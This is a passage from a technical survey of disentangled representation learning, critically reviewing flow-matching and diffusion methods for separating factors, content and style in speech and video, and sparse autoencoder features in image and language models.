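An appendix to Chi and colleagues' paper also reports the mutual information gap (MIG), alongside scores that match those of their ten-token models. On Shapes3D, MIG was only 0.509, although the FactorVAE score was 1.000 and DCI-D was 0.973. On Cars3D, MIG was 0.139. The low values suggest that a second latent often carries information about the same factor, even when the other two scores are nearly perfect.

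They also tested how well a classifier could learn from the tokens with few labels. With 100 labelled images from Shapes3D, the classifier kept 89.0 per cent of the accuracy it had with 10,000, compared with 86.3 per cent for DyGA and 77.2 per cent for EncDiff. On MPI3D the method's lead over DyGA was only 0.2 percentage points, well within the variation between runs. These ratios don't show which method is most accurate. A classifier that falls from 95 to 80 per cent accuracy keeps only 84 per cent of it, but is still more accurate than one that falls from 60 to 54 per cent and keeps 90 per cent.

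### What the ablation attributes to the penalty

Chi and colleagues removed the penalty in one version. In another, they replaced cross-attention with adaptive group normalisation, in which the code rescales the network's features. All versions had 20 tokens.

| Version | Cars3D, FactorVAE score | Cars3D, DCI-D | Shapes3D, FactorVAE score | Shapes3D, DCI-D | MPI3D, FactorVAE score | MPI3D, DCI-D |
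|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cross-attention | 0.954 | 0.308 | 0.865 | 0.684 | 0.695 | 0.440 |
| No penalty | 0.914 | 0.448 | 0.999 | 0.946 | 0.804 | 0.637 |
| Full method | 0.980 | 0.487 | 1.000 | 0.977 | 0.931 | 0.710 |

The penalty's largest effect was on MPI3D, where the FactorVAE score rose from 0.804 to 0.931 and DCI-D from 0.637 to 0.710. This is good evidence that the penalty helps. On Shapes3D there was little room for improvement, and the increase in DCI-D on Cars3D was about the size of the variation between runs. Cross-attention mattered more for DCI-D on all three datasets, as it did in EncDiff.

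The averages do not show which factors became easier to separate. If the penalty works by dividing the image into regions, it should help most with factors in different regions, such as background colour and object colour, and least with factors in the same region, such as object colour and object shape. Comparing scores for each factor with and without the penalty would test this, as would using a dataset such as ClevrTex, where each factor is a whole object in its own region.

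The ablation gives no consistent support for Chi and colleagues' argument that the deterministic paths of flow matching are a better geometric basis for separating factors than diffusion. Without the penalty, their model scored lower than EncDiff on MPI3D, by 0.068 on the FactorVAE score and 0.048 on DCI-D. Its DCI-D was also slightly lower on Shapes3D, but it did better on Cars3D. The comparison is loose because the two models share an encoder design but differ in some other settings.

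The two kinds of training also differ less than the argument implies. For the straight path, the velocity equals (z_t - z_0)/t. The network receives z_t and t as inputs, so it only has to estimate the noise z_0, and any error in that estimate is multiplied by 1/t in the velocity. The flow-matching loss is therefore the noise-prediction loss multiplied by 1/t². This weight is 100 at t = 0.1, where the code is mostly noise, and about 1.2 at t = 0.9.

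Rasal and colleagues' loss weighting, which improved EncDiff's separation, also gave more weight to noisy images, so any advantage of flow matching could come mainly from the noise levels it emphasises rather than the shape of its paths. One could check by training a diffusion model with the same loss weights.

### More tokens

The choice of how many tokens to use had a larger effect than the penalty:

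| Tokens | Cars3D, DCI-D | Shapes3D, DCI-D | MPI3D, DCI-D | MPI3D, FactorVAE score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.195 | 0.710 | 0.282 | 0.443 |
| 10 | 0.431 | 0.973 | 0.649 | 0.907 |
| 15 | 0.521 | 0.962 | 0.687 | 0.926 |
| 20 | 0.487 | 0.977 | 0.710 | 0.931 |
| 30 | 0.582 | 0.946 | 0.757 | 0.943 |

Five tokens are too few for Shapes3D, as with EncDiff, and also too few for MPI3D. Cars3D also benefited from more tokens, although it has only three labelled factors. This may be partly because its labels leave out colour, which the tokens still have to represent.

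Increasing the number of tokens from 10 to 30 on MPI3D raised DCI-D from 0.649 to 0.757 but lowered completeness from 0.609 to 0.573, which makes the rise in DCI-D harder to interpret. Chi and colleagues explain that several tokens can hold the same factor without lowering DCI-D, as long as each token holds only that factor. Informativeness did not fall, so the extra tokens did not make the factors harder to predict.

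The penalty may contribute to this pattern. If it favours giving every token its own region, one token could hold the colour of a wall's left side and another the colour of its right side. Each would be specific to wall colour, but neither would hold it completely. This explanation is untested, and completeness rose with more tokens on Cars3D.

Part of the rise in DCI-D may also be the inflation that Joshi and colleagues found with extra latents, since the number of tokens per factor rises from about 1.4 to 4.3.

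The loss of completeness matters more for control than one would expect from the DCI-D. To change a factor spread across three tokens, a user has to find all three and change them together, or risk giving the network a combination unlike those it was trained on.

### CelebA: better samples, unknown cost

On real photographs, Chi and colleagues compare six methods on separation and sample quality:

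| Method | TAD | FID |
|---|---|---|
| FactorVAE | 0.137 | 96.3 |
| DisDiff | 0.305 | 18.2 |
| FDAE | 0.275 | 18.8 |
| EncDiff | 0.638 | 14.8 |
| DyGA | 0.905 | 12.1 |
| Flow matching with the penalty | 0.913 | 7.8 |

The method's FID is about a third lower than DyGA's, and the difference is several times the variation between runs. The two methods are effectively tied on TAD. Jun and colleagues had reported a higher TAD of 0.954 for DyGA, which would put DyGA ahead.

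The table shows that a model can score well on both measures at once. It does not show whether separating the factors worsens FID, because the methods differ in many other ways. For example, the new method uses an adaptive solver that chooses its own step sizes, while DyGA takes 100 fixed steps. A better generator could improve FID by more than the separation worsens it. An FID of 7.8 may also not be the best a generator could achieve on these faces, since Zhang and colleagues' unconditional diffusion model had an FID of 5.94, though the evaluations differ.

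As with DisDiff, the FID may partly measure reconstruction, because the method has no distribution for sampling new tokens. Tokens that mixed all the factors could reconstruct the photographs just as well.

The ablation compares the same system with and without the penalty, so it could have isolated the penalty's effect on reconstruction quality, but it reports only disentanglement scores. There is no FID for the version without the penalty, and no squared error or LPIPS for any version, so that effect is unknown.

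Chi and colleagues' method of choosing the penalty's weight makes any loss of quality even harder to detect. They tried 0, 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, and selected the largest value that improved the diversity of the factors without degrading the flow-matching loss or sample quality. This rule excludes any weight that visibly worsened either one. They did not select 0.1, so it must have failed one of these tests. A stronger penalty on overlap should not make the components more alike, so it probably worsened the loss or the samples. If so, there is a trade-off, and the published results come from a point just before it becomes noticeable. The FID and reconstruction error at all five weights would show where it begins.

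Judging from the equations, a large weight on the penalty could do harm by leading the network to move the code too slowly where masks overlap. The penalty counts each location in proportion to its squared speed, so slowing the code there can lower it. For example, if three locations have equal speed, and one belongs to the first token, one to the second, and the third to both equally, the squared cosine is 0.04. Halving the speed at the shared location lowers it to about 0.003, but the code there would then not reach its correct value.

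At a weight of 0.01, the penalty does little to favor seriously wrong velocities. A squared cosine cannot exceed 1, so the penalty adds at most 0.01 to the loss. An error of 0.1 in each number in the code adds as much as this maximum if the flow-matching loss averages over those numbers, and far more if it sums over them.

Such a weak penalty can still improve separation when mixed and separate tokens fit the images almost equally well, because it can then determine which kind the model learns. This makes a small loss of reconstruction quality plausible on simple data, but is weaker evidence that the loss would be small on photographs.

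### Claims about alignment and priority

Chi and colleagues made a stronger claim about the penalty in the first version of their paper than in the current one. In the original abstract, they wrote that the penalty reduces leakage and enforces "explicit semantic alignment", meaning that each part of the code corresponds to a factor a person could name. In the current conclusion, they write that it "discourages overlap among token-associated velocity components" and thereby encourages separation. The newer wording fits the equations better, because the penalty acts on overlap, and any correspondence with named factors has to come from the encoder, the cross-attention or the data.

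The current text also describes the results more cautiously. The earlier text reports consistent improvements over other methods. The current conclusion reports improved average DCI-D scores and a lower FID than the diffusion models in the comparison, and presents the swaps as illustrations of control.

In the first version, Chi and colleagues also describe their work as the first study of flow matching for general disentangled representation learning. The word "general" matters because Ma, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *SCFlow*, had already used flow matching to separate style from content. They train a model only to merge the two, but the mapping is reversible, so running it backwards separates them. This avoids having to define in advance where style ends and content begins. Chi and colleagues cite that work but consider it tailored to a specific setting. In Ma and colleagues' model,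 the separate parts are at one end of the path, whereas Chi and colleagues' masks divide the velocity at every point along it.

Another option is to leave the flow's own code mixed and add a separate set of controls. Researchers have done this with a normalising flow, an older kind of invertible model that maps data to codes with a simple distribution. They train a second network to turn factor labels into codes that resemble those of real data, with one number controlling each of several smooth transformations. The flow then decodes these codes. On handwritten digits, adding the second network improved FID from 16.88 to 10.80, so control and sample quality improved together. The model also reached a perfect DCI on dSprites, though this is less impressive because it used labels. Factors were still linked in drug-like molecules, where raising the requested drug-likeness from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered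 a measure of how readily the molecule dissolves in fat from 3.63 to 2.77. The two properties may be correlated in the training molecules, in which case the change reflects the data, but a chemist who wanted to alter only one would still have altered both.

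## Separating content from style in speech, video and other real data

Nobody can list every factor in a voice recording or a video, so researchers often try to split such data into two parts, such as the words and the voice. In *Can Diffusion Models Disentangle?*, Wang, Mirza and colleagues (2025) call the two parts *content* and *style*, and ask when a diffusion model can separate them. Style is their term for the part that has labels. They treat a speaker's emotion as style in their theory but as content in their experiments.

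### Limiting what the content code can hold

In this model, content Z and style G are independent, and together they determine a recording X, apart from a little noise. The training data include G but not Z. For example, each recording might come with the speaker's name but no transcript. An encoder computes a content code from the recording, and a diffusion model learns to rebuild the recording from this code and the style label.

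The code and the style are *ε-disentangled* if their mutual information is at most ε. They are *editable* if recordings rebuilt from their own codes and styles have nearly the same distribution as real recordings, and that distribution hardly changes when each code is instead paired with a style from another recording.

To keep style out of the code, training adds a penalty when the code carries more than ρ units of information about the recording. The reasoning rests on an identity:

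I(code; G) = I(code; X) + I(G; X) - I(code, G; X)

Suppose a recording contains 5 bits of content and 3 bits of style. The decoder receives the style separately, so it needs only the 5 bits of content from the code. If ρ is 5, the code has no room to repeat the style, and the identity gives 5 + 3 - 8 = 0 bits of leakage. If ρ is 6, one bit of style can leak into the code. If ρ is 4, the model loses one bit of content and reconstruction gets worse. Unlike the β penalty in a VAE, this penalty is zero below the limit, but setting the limit requires knowing how much information the content holds, which nobody knows for real speech.

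An early version of the paper includes a theorem that leakage is of order ε, given the right limit and sufficiently little noise. Under further assumptions, edited recordings are within a distance of order √ε of the real distribution. Leakage of 0.01 could therefore correspond to a distance of around 0.1.

However, one of this theorem's assumptions cannot hold for any data in which both content and style vary. Let λ_z and λ_g be the fastest rates at which content and style can change as the recording changes, and let λ be the fastest rate at which the recording can change with either of them. The theorem requires λ(λ_z + λ_g) to be close to 1. But when the content changes and the style stays fixed, going from content to recording and back must return the same content, so λλ_z is at least 1. Likewise, λλ_g is at least 1, so λ(λ_z + λ_g) is at least 2. The bound in the proof therefore never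 falls below one bit of leakage.

The bit-counting argument still explains why limiting information might help. Wang and colleagues also reworked the theory for the version published at NeurIPS. The reworked theory covers partial labels, several views of the same content, and data from which the factors cannot be recovered exactly, so the objection may not apply to it.

### When an edit changes the content

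An edit can change the content of a particular recording even when disentanglement and editability are perfect. Wang and colleagues call this *content distortion* and give an example, in which the content is a single number, to prove that it can happen.

Let Z be the change in pitch at the end of a sentence, positive for a question and negative for a statement, with both equally common. Suppose there are two speakers, A and B, and the encoder stores Z when A speaks and -Z when B speaks. The code has the same distribution for both speakers, so it can't be used to tell who spoke. The decoder receives the speaker's identity and can undo the sign change, so reconstruction is perfect.

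Converting one of A's questions to B's voice turns it into a statement, because the decoder reverses the stored number. With randomly chosen speakers, half of all swaps reverse the pitch. The converted recordings as a group still contain the right mix of questions and statements in each voice, so a measure like FID would not detect the error. Converting the recording to B and back to A does not reveal it either, because the two reversals cancel.

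Labels for the style therefore remove only some of the ambiguity that Locatello and colleagues proved for unlabelled data. Wang and colleagues propose to remove more of it with copies of the training examples that have the same content but a different style. The encoder turns each copy into a code, and the decoder must rebuild the original from that code and the original's style label. The reversing encoder would fail, because it would encode a copy in B's voice as -Z, which the decoder would turn into the wrong pitch for A.

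This works only to the extent that the copies differ from the originals in style. Wang and colleagues prove that, for fixed content, the code can contain no more information about the original's style than the copy's style does. If both recordings come from the same microphone, for example, the encoder can store the microphone's sound as if it were content. Any method that identifies content by what two views share has this weakness, since the views may also share characteristics of the speaker or the room.

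### A model in which the score splits exactly

Content distortion cannot occur in a simpler model where content and style occupy perpendicular directions:

x = A_Z Z + A_G G

The columns of the matrices A_Z and A_G are perpendicular unit vectors that together span the whole space. Diffusion adds equal, independent noise in every direction, so the content part of x and the style part stay independent at every noise level. The log-probability is then a sum of two terms, and so is its gradient:

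s(x) = A_Z s_Z(A_Zᵀx) + A_G s_G(A_Gᵀx)

Here s_Z and s_G are the scores of the noisy content and the noisy style. This is the earlier paint and lighting example with zero overlap. The two kinds of attribution agree because changing the style changes only the style's share. The content code is the same projection for every speaker, so its sign cannot reverse for just one of them.

Wang and colleagues train a network with one branch for each part. They add a *style guidance* loss, which rewards the style branch for explaining as much of the score as it can alone. They prove that the correct directions minimise the total loss, and that gradient training finds them for an infinitely wide two-layer network. Their error bound scales roughly as d^2.5/√n for d dimensions and n examples, so doubling the dimensions requires about 32 times as many examples for the same guarantee.

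In a test with five content dimensions, five style dimensions and 4,000 examples, training did much better than such a bound would suggest. The error in the recovered directions was below 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 when the style guidance weight was large enough.

Real data rarely have this structure in raw form. A picture's background colour appears only where the object does not cover it, so colour and shape multiply instead of adding. The features that neural networks compute from speech may come closer to it. Wang and colleagues cite a 2023 study that found speaker and phonetic information in orthogonal subspaces of such features.

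### Recolouring digits and converting voices

The image experiments used U-Nets trained with a simpler form of style guidance. The network learns to denoise each picture given both its content and its style, and also with the content blanked out. The second task encourages the network to use the style label, and the weight on this task sets the strength of the guidance.

In one experiment, the network had to give a handwritten digit a chosen background colour without seeing matched pairs in training. In another, it had to remove a random colour shift from the small photographs of CIFAR-10 without ever seeing clean ones. The table compares its outputs with the correct pictures, averaged over two runs:

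| Style guidance weight | Digits, squared error | Digits, LPIPS | Photographs, squared error | Photographs, LPIPS | Photographs, SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.05 |
| 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.35 | 0.61 | 0.05 |
| 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.07 |

Quality improved or levelled off all the way to the largest weight, with no sign of a trade-off, but these figures measure control rather than reconstruction because the correct picture is the edited one. Without guidance, the digit model copied its input, which is a complete failure at recolouring but would be nearly perfect as reconstruction. Measuring any loss in reconstruction quality from the guidance would require testing each model on rebuilding pictures in their original colours.

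The photographs also remain poor at every weight. An SSIM of 0.07 means that the output shares almost no local structure with the correct picture. At weight 0 the squared error is 0.44, while a plain mid-grey rectangle would have an error of at most 0.25 when pixel values run from 0 to 1.

Wang and colleagues used Diff-VC, an existing diffusion model that converts a speech recording to another person's voice. They converted each recording to the voices of several target speakers, trained one classifier per target speaker, and combined the classifiers' predictions by voting. If conversion removes differences between speakers but keeps the content, the classifiers should work better on speakers who were not in the training data.

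They tried this on recognising emotions, grading the severity of ALS (a disease that weakens the muscles used in speech) and detecting Alzheimer's disease. KNN-VC and TriAAN-VC are voice converters that do not use diffusion. F1 combines precision and recall, and higher is better. These are the results with majority voting:

| Conversion | Emotion, accuracy | ALS severity, F1 | Alzheimer's, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
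| None | 71.5 | 54.9 | 70.6 |
| Pitch shifting | 61.1 | 57.6 | 77.1 |
| KNN-VC | 71.4 | 64.8 | 79.2 |
| TriAAN-VC | 66.8 | 61.7 | 77.1 |
| Diff-VC | 96.5 | 50.3 | 66.7 |

Diff-VC cut the error in emotion recognition from 28.5 to 3.5 per cent. A gain this large needs to be replicated, especially since neither of the other converters helped. On both health tasks, results were worse with Diff-VC than with no conversion, but better with the other converters. Wang and colleagues suspect that Diff-VC was trained on little impaired speech. If so, it may have removed slurring and slowness along with the original voice, which would be a loss of content.

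These results are only indirect evidence about separation. They indicate whether the emotion or the illness was preserved after conversion, but a classifier could detect either one even if traces of the original speaker remained. They also don't test style guidance, because Diff-VC was already trained.

### What stays fixed in a video and what moves

A video's latent code can be split without labels because some properties, such as a person's face, stay fixed while others change from frame to frame. *DiffSDA* (Zisling, Naiman and colleagues, 2026) uses this difference to train a diffusion model with one *static* code for the whole sequence and a small *dynamic* code for each frame. Recurrent networks compute both kinds of code, and the decoder denoises each frame using the static code and that frame's dynamic code.

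Zisling and colleagues train only with a denoising loss and rely on the model's design to separate static from dynamic content. All frames share the static code, so it cannot easily describe how they differ, and the dynamic codes are too small to hold much information about a face. The size of the dynamic code plays the same role as Wang and colleagues' limit ρ. A code that is too large can also store information about the face, while one that is too small loses some of the movement.

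Unlike most of the methods described so far, DiffSDA does not assume that its static and dynamic codes are independent. A second diffusion model learns their joint distribution, so DiffSDA can also generate new sequences, which DisDiff could not do from its codes alone. Allowing dependence between the codes improved generation quality by 13 per cent, which directly measures how much an independence assumption can reduce sample quality. The improvement makes sense for people, because their movements vary with age and build.

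In the swap tests, the model combines the static code of one video with the dynamic codes of another. AED, the average Euclidean distance, compares features of the images to check whether the person stayed the same. AKD, the average keypoint distance, compares the positions of points such as the corners of the mouth to check whether the movement did. Both are better when lower. The table compares DiffSDA with the better of two earlier models, SPYL and DBSE, on three sets of face videos and one of people practising tai chi:

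| Dataset | Measure | Rebuilt, earlier model | Rebuilt, DiffSDA | Swapped, earlier model | Swapped, DiffSDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUG | AED | 0.49 | 0.11 | 0.766 | 0.751 |
| VoxCeleb | AED | 0.99 | 0.37 | 1.026 | 0.846 |
| CelebV-HQ | AED | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.631 | 0.540 |
| TaiChi-HD | AED | 0.29 | 0.001 | 0.325 | 0.326 |
| MUG | AKD | 0.47 | 0.06 | 1.118 | 0.802 |
| VoxCeleb | AKD | 2.27 | 1.09 | 4.705 | 2.793 |
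| CelebV-HQ | AKD | 13.8 | 1.26 | 28.69 | 6.932 |
| TaiChi-HD | AKD | 3.83 | 0.10 | 6.312 | 2.143 |

DiffSDA is clearly better at transferring movement. Its advantage in preserving the person's identity is large when it reconstructs a video but nearly disappears after a swap on MUG and TaiChi-HD. Some increase in identity error is unavoidable after a swap, because the same face looks different with another expression. Still, if the static code were the reason for the excellent reconstructions, more of the advantage would probably remain.

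Much of the detail in DiffSDA's reconstructions probably comes from the noisy version of the frames that its decoder receives along with the compact codes, as it came from the recovered noise in PDAE. On TaiChi-HD, DiffSDA's squared error was 0.0000002, compared with 0.007 for DBSE. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, rounding them to the 256 levels of an ordinary image file already gives an error of about 0.0000013, and compact codes are unlikely to record a video more precisely than its own file does. On the two higher-resolution datasets, DiffSDA's errors were 0.0005 and 0.0006, still six to twenty times lower than those of the earlier models.

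DiffSDA also transferred movement to datasets it had not trained on. When Zisling and colleagues applied movements from VoxCeleb to a close-up of a face from MUG, the model changed the expression and added details to match the other person's body pose. They present this as successful adaptation, but the framing of a shot usually stays fixed during a clip, so it should belong to the static code by the method's definition. If the framing transferred with the movement, the dynamic codes contained static information.

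They looked for finer factors within the static code using principal component analysis, as GANSpace did for StyleGAN. One direction made faces look more masculine or feminine, and others changed skin tone or blurred the image.

The speech experiments tested whether each code could identify the speaker. They used the equal error rate, which is the error rate when a system is set to accept wrong speakers as often as it rejects the right one. This rate should be low for the static code and close to chance (50 per cent) for the dynamic codes.

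| Method | TIMIT, static | TIMIT, dynamic | LibriSpeech, static | LibriSpeech, dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPYL | 3.41 | 33.22 | 24.87 | 49.76 |
| DBSE | 3.50 | 34.62 | 16.75 | 22.61 |
| DiffSDA | 4.43 | 46.72 | 11.02 | 45.94 |

On TIMIT, DiffSDA's static code identified speakers slightly less well than those of the earlier models, but its dynamic codes contained much less information about the speaker. The dynamic codes scored 50 per cent, which is good evidence against leakage. Codes containing no information would get the same score, so it doesn't indicate whether the dynamic codes preserved the spoken words.

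The same method works on medical records and other time series. A classifier using the static code of a patient's measurements identified the type of intensive care unit with a score of 64.6, compared with 56.9 for DBSE and 62.0 for a supervised model.

### Removing what is already known

Scientists often have labels for the obvious factors and want to find the ones they have missed. In *What We Don't C*, Rogers, Croft and colleagues (2025) remove the known factors from an existing code and keep the rest. They train a flow-matching model on the codes of a frozen, pretrained VAE, with the known factors as labels. Then they run the flow backwards, from an image's code to noise, while supplying that image's labels. They treat the resulting noise as a new code for the factors the labels leave out.

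For example, suppose each code is a single number, and the codes of two classes follow bell curves centred on 3 and -3, both with a standard deviation of 0.5. Given the class, the reversed flow subtracts the centre and divides by the standard deviation. Codes of 3.5 and -2.5 therefore both become 1, so the result keeps each code's distance from its centre but not its class. Running the flow forwards from 1 with the other class label turns 3.5 into -2.5, so the method also gives control over the class.

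Rogers and colleagues tested this with four clusters of points in a plane. With full guidance from the labels, the new code contained no information about the cluster, and a linear model perfectly recovered each point's position relative to its cluster's centre. Without guidance, R² for this position was about 0.3. Weaker guidance removed less of the information about the cluster.

They then coloured handwritten digits at random and gave the flow each image's digit and its amounts of red and green, but not blue. In a two-dimensional map of the original VAE codes, the digits formed obvious groups and blue showed no clear pattern. In the map of the new codes, the groups had almost disappeared and a gradient of blue was visible. They also applied the method to photographs of galaxies, where astronomers could label a newly found factor, remove it too, and look for others.

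Some traces of the digit remained in the codes, and these must come from errors in the learned flow. Rogers and colleagues expected traces because a feature such as straightness helps to identify a 1. But a perfect flow would give every digit's codes the same distribution, so nothing in them could identify the digit. The codes would keep only how straight a stroke is compared with other examples of the same digit. Scientists who remove a known factor this way therefore also lose whatever other factors have in common with it.

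The flow is reversible, so the new code and the labels together determine the original VAE code. The split therefore does not reduce reconstruction quality, apart from numerical error. The VAE could use a β of only 0.0001, which favours reconstruction, because it did not have to separate anything. However, the method needs labels for everything it removes and leaves the remaining factors mixed.

In principle, the flow could still distort content by rearranging the remaining factors differently for each label. Rogers and colleagues argue that flow matching preserves the structure of these factors because it approximates optimal transport, which moves the data as little as possible. This is true in the example with one number, where a reversal cannot happen because paths along a line cannot cross. In higher dimensions, straight training paths do not guarantee optimal transport, because averaging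 bends the paths the model follows.

### When the measure leaks

Factors in real data are usually correlated, so a measure of separation can indicate leakage where there is none. Suppose a speaker's age and speaking rate have a correlation of -0.6, and a model separates them perfectly, with age in the static code and rate in the dynamic codes. A linear model could still predict rate from the static code with an R² of 0.36, because age predicts rate. Training the model to lower this R² would require removing correct information about age.

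Correlation between factors can also make a failure hard to detect. If the dynamic codes held a second copy of the speaker's age and nothing about the rate, they would still predict the rate with an R² of 0.36. With a correlation of -0.9, the R² would be 0.81, and the codes would seem to capture most of the rate.

The speaker test has a similar weakness. LibriSpeech consists of people reading audiobooks, so two recordings of one person may come from the same book. Dynamic codes that held only the words could then help identify the speaker, so an equal error rate below 50 per cent would not prove that the voice had leaked into them. Classifiers can also mislead. Zisling and colleagues note that when a model gives one person another's smile, a classifier may label it as a different expression, since people smile differently.

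A better test is to hold one factor fixed and check whether its code still carries information about the other. Among speakers of the same age, a perfect static code carries no information about speaking rate, so the false alarm disappears. The test also detects the encoder that reversed the pitch for speaker B. Its code carries no information about the speaker overall, but among sentences with the same rise in pitch, it is positive for A and negative for B. The test requires labels for both parts, including content labels, which the methods in this section were designed to work without.

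## Sparse features in large image and language models

Most of the methods described so far either train a model to separate its factors or require labels for them. Neither approach is practical for the huge number of concepts in a large image or language model. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) instead looks for factors in an already trained model, without labels.

A network passes its intermediate results from layer to layer as long lists of numbers, called activations. Let x be one such list, for example the activations at one location in a picture or one word in a text. An SAE writes x as a sum of directions from a learned dictionary:

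x = b + z_1 d_1 + z_2 d_2 + ... + z_m d_m + e

Each direction d_i is a *feature*, and z_i is how strongly it is active. The constant b is the same for every x, and the error e is whatever the features fail to capture. The dictionary usually has several times as many features as x has numbers, but only a few are active at once. Training minimises the average of

|e|² + λ × (number of active features)

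The number of active features has no useful gradient, so some SAEs penalise the sum of the z_i instead. Others drop the penalty and keep only the k largest values.

EncDiff's factor tokens steer the generator during training, whereas SAE features describe activations that the model already computes. For SAEs, reconstruction therefore means rebuilding those activations, and the loss of quality is how much worse the output becomes when the rebuilt activations replace the originals.

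Editing can avoid this cost. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, describe a common procedure that sets one feature's activation z_f to a chosen value α, decodes the result and adds the original error e back. All the other terms are unchanged, so the new state is

x + (α - z_f) d_f

This is the same kind of edit as moving a StyleGAN code along a direction. If α equals z_f, the edit changes nothing, even if the SAE is very inaccurate, so a successful edit is not evidence that the dictionary explains most of x. The edit also leaves in place any part of the factor that is in e or in other features.

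### What the features of SDXL Turbo do

In *One-Step is Enough*, Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on SDXL Turbo, a text-to-image diffusion model that can generate an image in a single step. They chose the four transformer blocks with the most influence on the image and trained a separate SAE on what each block adds to the activations. The main SAEs had 5,120 features for activations with 1,280 dimensions.

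GPT-4o captioned the features of one block, down.2.1, from pictures that activated them. The captions included eyewear, luxury kitchens and spectator seating. Pictures that strongly activated the same feature had an average similarity of 0.76 according to CLIP, a network that compares images and text, compared with 0.65 for single neurons and 0.57 for random pictures. But when Surkov and colleagues generated pictures from the 100 prompts closest to a feature's caption, the feature was active in only 60 per cent of them on average. Inaccurate captions may explain some of the misses.

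Features in the down.2.1 block mostly affected composition, those in up.0.0 added local detail, and those in up.0.1 controlled colour and texture. In a picture of a sloth in a tuxedo at a barbecue party, switching off one down.2.1 feature removed the strings of lights, and switching off another removed the umbrellas.

Edits also changed other parts of the picture. Surkov and colleagues measured the change in each pixel on a scale from 0 to 765. When they strongly amplified a feature in up.0.1, the average change was 69 where the feature was active and 22 where it was not. In down.2.1 the changes were 101 and 79, so the effect was hardly local at all. (The caption of their table gives the two areas in the opposite order, but their text describes larger changes inside the active area.)

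To measure the cost of substitution, they replaced one block's contribution with its SAE reconstruction and compared the new picture with the original:

| Block | Variance explained, k = 5 | LPIPS, k = 5 | Variance explained, k = 10 | LPIPS, k = 10 | Variance explained, k = 20 | LPIPS, k = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| down.2.1 | 67.8% | 0.304 | 73.7% | 0.258 | 78.8% | 0.219 |
| mid.0 | 50.8% | 0.185 | 58.8% | 0.163 | 66.5% | 0.133 |
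| up.0.0 | 57.2% | 0.197 | 64.2% | 0.162 | 70.6% | 0.130 |
| up.0.1 | 59.5% | 0.178 | 67.1% | 0.145 | 74.2% | 0.110 |

Allowing more active features reduced the damage in every block. Substitution in down.2.1 changed the images most, even though the SAE explained that block's activations best. A small error in composition can move whole objects, so explained variance is a poor guide to how much the images change.

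The LPIPS of 0.258 is slightly worse than the 0.23 that e4e scored when reconstructing faces, though Surkov and colleagues call the deviations minor. The two scores are only loosely comparable because they come from different images. LPIPS also doesn't measure whether the altered pictures look less realistic; that would require a measure such as FID.

They also tested control by transferring features between two generations, such as from a picture of a pig to one of a bunny. In eight of nine kinds of edit, SAE features brought the picture closer to the requested edit than single neurons or the full difference in activations did, for the same amount of overall change. The exception was deleting objects, which sometimes reappeared elsewhere in the picture. The method has to generate the target picture first to choose the features.

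### One feature compared with a new prompt

*D-Scope* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) chooses a feature from a text description alone. It embeds the image patches that activate each feature most strongly and picks the feature whose patches best match a request such as "red dress". It then adds that feature's direction to the activations inside a mask around the dress.

They tested 1,000 edits of colour, material and similar attributes. The *gain* is the increase in similarity between the masked region and the request, as measured by SigLIP 2, a network similar to CLIP. The table shows the best dictionary for each of two image generators. The "full difference" is a direction computed from the activations for the original and edited prompts, so it uses information that the single feature does not.

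| Method | SANA-Sprint, gain × 1000 | SANA-Sprint, LPIPS outside the mask | Nitro-1-PixArt, gain × 1000 | Nitro-1-PixArt, LPIPS outside the mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New prompt | 37.9 | 0.393 | 36.4 | 0.290 |
| Full difference | 38.8 | 0.147 | 29.0 | 0.060 |
| Single SAE feature | 33.4 | 0.166 | 22.6 | 0.054 |

Editing a single feature produced 86 per cent of the gain from using the full difference on SANA-Sprint and 78 per cent on Nitro-1-PixArt. Rewriting the prompt had a larger effect on the target but changed the rest of the picture far more, partly because the mask restricted the feature edits but not the new prompt.

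Even with the mask, the edits changed the image outside it, because later layers pass information between locations. Xu and colleagues chose the strength with the highest gain for each edit, which probably made these unwanted changes larger. In one example, doubling the strength nearly doubled the change outside the mask without increasing the gain.

They also trained 150 SAEs and found that accurate reconstruction does not guarantee a useful dictionary. One SAE explained 99.97 per cent of the variance while using only 1.5 per cent of its features. This may be partly because they pool all the numbers in the activations when calculating variance, so fixed differences between channels count towards it. Suppose one channel has a mean of 100 and another a mean of 0, both with a standard deviation of 1. A constant reconstruction of 100 and 0 would then explain 99.96 per cent of the variance without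 capturing any difference between pictures. *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models* (2026) likewise concludes that reconstruction fidelity alone cannot rank dictionaries for interpretation.

### Erasing a concept

Other researchers use SAEs to stop an image model from drawing an unwanted concept. *SAeUron* (Cywiński and Deja, 2025) finds features that are much more active for prompts with that concept than for others. During generation, it multiplies their activations by a negative number and keeps the error term. *SharedSAE* (Lei and Yao, 2026) uses one dictionary for four blocks and all 50 steps of SDXL, the slower model from which SDXL Turbo derives. On 142 prompts that tend to produce nudity, a detector flagged 59 of the original pictures but only one after the edit. With the best earlier method in the comparison, it flagged 16.

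Their dictionary left 40 per cent of the variance unexplained, compared with 49 per cent for separate SAEs on each block. It therefore controls this concept well without describing most other details of the activations. For nudity, the method subtracts up to about five times each chosen feature's contribution, subject to a cap. Subtracting the contribution once should be enough if those features held the whole concept, so the larger multiple suggests that other features, the error term or other layers carry some of it.

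### How much a language model loses

In a language model, one can replace the activations at some layer with their reconstruction and measure how much worse the model predicts the next word. Researchers usually report *loss recovered*:

(loss with activations deleted - loss with reconstruction) / (loss with activations deleted - original loss)

It is 1 if the substitution does no harm and 0 if it is as bad as deleting the activations. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives these figures for SAEs with about 16,000 features on Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google. The SAEs also differ in their training data:

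| Average number of active features | Loss recovered |
|---|---|
| 977 | 0.982 |
| 1,176 | 0.993 |
| 1,701 | 0.995 |
| 1,987 | 0.997 |

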